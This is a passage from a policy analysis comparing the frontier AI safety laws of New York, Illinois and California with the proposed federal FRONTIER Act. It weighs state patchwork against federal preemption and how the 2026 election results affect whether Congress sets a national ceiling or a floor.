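The three states with frontier AI laws use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, and they require much the same safety framework. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte. State laws on frontier models could become such a patchwork, but they are not one now.

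A developer can obey all three state laws by writing its framework in the detail New York requires, reporting incidents within 72 hours, hiring the auditor Illinois requires and sending each state its own filings. This duplicates some paperwork, but no state forbids what another requires.

The laws could still diverge. New York's regulator can write further rules, and California may pass AB 1 or SB 27. Virginia passed a law in 2026 to study independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If ten states each required a different weapons test before release, the cost and delay would be much greater than today. Congress could prevent that with a narrow rule on tests, without overriding every state requirement to publish or report.

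Illinois and California accept the case for uniform rules on frontier AI within their own borders. Illinois bars its cities and counties from making their own rules, and SB 53 bars local rules in California adopted since the start of 2025. A supporter of federal preemption can fairly ask why Illinois should hold Chicago to a statewide rule but reject a national one. The best answer is that Illinois passed safety duties when it restricted its cities, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without creating any federal duties to replace them. That answer is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which does contain such duties.

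### After the November elections

H.R. 9925 was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Trahan, who wants to protect stronger state laws, will then be in the majority party, and Obernolte will be in the minority.

This makes a ceiling harder to pass, but it does not ensure that a floor will become law. Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. In *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with letting every state add stricter rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as an opening for lighter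 regulation that both sides could accept. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing, although the new Congress could pass a federal standard. State laws could still differ if that standard were a floor.
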